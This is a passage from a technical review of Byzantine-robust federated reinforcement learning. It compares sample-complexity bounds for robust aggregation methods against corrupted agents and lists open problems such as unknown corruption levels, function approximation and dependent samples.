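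Even a small network can lose the advantage over learning alone. With ten corrupted agents, the corruption term is d/100 until d reaches 360, so the advantage disappears at about 100 parameters, fewer than the 114 in a CartPole policy with one hidden layer of 16 units.

In large networks, one corrupted agent is enough to make the corruption term larger than the clean term, and the saving over a lone agent disappears at about f = √N/2 corrupted agents. With 100 agents, the sample requirement is 96% of a lone agent's when five are corrupted and 136% when six are. The bounds for Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median are weaker still, and show no saving over a lone agent even when every agent is honest.

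The trimmed mean may still work on neural networks, because much of Δ² comes from how the bound was derived. With the tighter measure of Allouah and colleagues, λ² for the trimmed mean is about 0.07 instead of 4.4, ignoring constants. The sample requirement is then about 8% of a lone agent's, which is a useful saving. However, the corruption term is of order α instead of α², so the trimmed mean would lose its linear speedup after about one corrupted agent, as median of means does.

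A tighter bound on λ cannot restore the √N limit. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, where the trimmed mean discarded every 1, λ² must be at least 0.058, close to the upper bound of 0.07.

The limit could still hold for the noise that policy gradients produce. In the example, every coordinate has a few extreme honest values, which is the worst case for trimming. If the noise in each coordinate is bell-shaped, corrupted agents can shift the trimmed mean by only about α times that noise, up to a logarithmic factor. Adding the squared shifts over all coordinates gives an error of about α times the typical distance of an honest report from the mean, regardless of the number of parameters. Res-NHARPG's reports average many gradient estimates, which should make the noise more bell-shaped as training goes on. But its proof bounds only the length of the whole error vector, so it would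 need a new argument that covers each coordinate separately.

### Lower bounds for policies

Ganesh and colleagues call Res-NHARPG optimal based on a borrowed lower bound that uses a linear function on an interval. One obstacle to applying this bound to policy gradients is that expected reward is bounded while policy parameters can take any value, and a linear function is bounded everywhere only if it is constant. This gap in the optimality argument matters only when f exceeds √N. Below that, the clean term is larger, and a known lower bound for a single learner already shows that this term is necessary.

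The construction behind Maity and Mitra's lower bound for Q-learning can fill part of this gap. Suppose there is one state and two actions. Action A always pays a known amount. Action B pays αR/√T more than A on average in one case and αR/√T less in the other, where R is the standard deviation of B's rewards. Suppose also that each agent draws all its rewards for B in advance. A corrupted agent draws a false sequence, chosen as in the original proof, and then follows the protocol honestly.

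The server receives reports with the same distribution in both cases, even if it adapts its policy to earlier reports, so it chooses B equally often in both. In one case, its policy loses at least αR/(2√T) per decision, so bringing the loss below ε takes at least α²R²/(4ε²) samples per agent. This bound depends on α and ε in the same way as the corruption terms of Res-NHARPG and Byzan-UCBVI. As in the original proof, each agent is corrupted with probability α.

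Three gaps remain:

- For Res-NHARPG, a full proof needs an example that satisfies the condition on Fisher information, which ordinary softmax policies do not.
- For regret, the corruption term in Byzan-UCBVI's bound also contains the factor L²|S|√|A|. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, this is about 1,400, and the argument above does not show that any of it is necessary. Chen and colleagues also leave open the exact lower bound when agents have different amounts of data.
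- For the squared gradient, Fan and colleagues call their corruption term unavoidable, but ordinary softmax policies can avoid it in a useless way. A server with no data can choose a policy that almost always takes the same action in each state, and its gradient is close to zero. A meaningful lower bound would have to exclude such policies or measure lost reward instead.

### When the server does not know α

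Most of these methods need an upper bound on the number of corrupted agents, and a cautious bound increases the number of samples required. If the server of a 100-agent federation assumes 49 corrupted agents when there are none, the α² rule requires 25% of a lone agent's samples instead of 1%. The tests on the frozen lake and the other small tasks included some of this overhead, because the server always assumed 1% corruption, even when every agent was honest.

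A solution would need only about (1/N + α²)/ε² samples, whatever the true α is, without being given α. The median may work for Q-learning because computing it does not require α. If each agent averages n observations before it reports, skew in the observations can move the median of these averages away from their mean by about 1/n, in units of the noise in one observation. The sampling error of N combined reports is about 1/√(nN) in the same units, so the skew hardly matters once n is much larger than N. A proof would also have to allow for agents that visit the same state–action pair different numbers of times.

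### Beyond tables

Robust Async-Fed-Q requires every agent to visit every state–action pair often. With a million pairs, 100 agents and γ = 0.9, its theorem requires more than a trillion steps from each agent. Maity and Mitra, as well as Chen and colleagues, suggest further work on function approximation, which replaces the table of Q-values with a formula that has fewer parameters.

An earlier method by Jadbabaie and colleagues handles linear formulas, but only for bandits, which are problems where actions do not affect future states. It also allows different agents to be corrupted in different episodes, which Byzan-UCBVI does not. However, according to Chen and colleagues, the earlier method's bound on regret per agent does not fall as agents join, even when α is zero, so it guarantees robustness but not a saving in samples.

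A useful guarantee for function approximation would have a noise term that falls as 1/√N and a corruption term that doesn't grow with the number of parameters. Chen and colleagues cite efficient robust estimators for high-dimensional data. A neural policy usually has far more parameters than the federation has agents, so a proof would have to show that these estimators still work with so few reports. The proof would also have to bound how errors build up over rounds, because approximating the Bellman update can undo the contraction that shrinks errors in the tabular case.

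### When corrupted reports steer exploration

In Robust Async-Fed-Q, each honest agent collects data with its own fixed policy, so false reports cannot change how often it visits each state–action pair. Most practical methods collect data with the policy they are learning, which false reports can change. If false reports make honest agents visit an important pair in 0.1% of steps instead of 10%, each agent needs about 100 times as many steps to learn that pair's value. That would cancel the linear speedup from 100 agents, even if the server combined every report perfectly.

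In tabular problems, Byzan-UCBVI's exploration bonus prevents corrupted agents from making visits to important actions too rare. A comparable result for neural policies would have to show that corrupted agents cannot push the visit rates of these actions below some known level. The policy gradient guarantees do not show this. Those for FedPG-BR and ByzPG ensure only a small gradient, and the one for Res-NHARPG assumes a lower limit on Fisher information for every policy that training might reach.

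### Using every step of a trajectory

Maity and Mitra handle dependent samples by thinning, which required 140 times as many steps in their test on a ring of six states. Dependence raised the error by only about a fifth, and about 1.5 times as many samples would offset that, so the theorem requires almost 100 times as many steps as would be needed in this example. Even with 67,200 steps per agent, the thinned version had an error of 3.03, compared with 0.008 for the same number of independent samples.

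A better theorem would use every step of each trajectory and keep both the 1/√N noise term and the α in the corruption term. Different agents' trajectories are still independent of one another, so the server's robust rule would not have to change. The proof would need a tight bound on the error of one honest agent's report when its samples depend on one another and the number of visits to each state-action pair is random.
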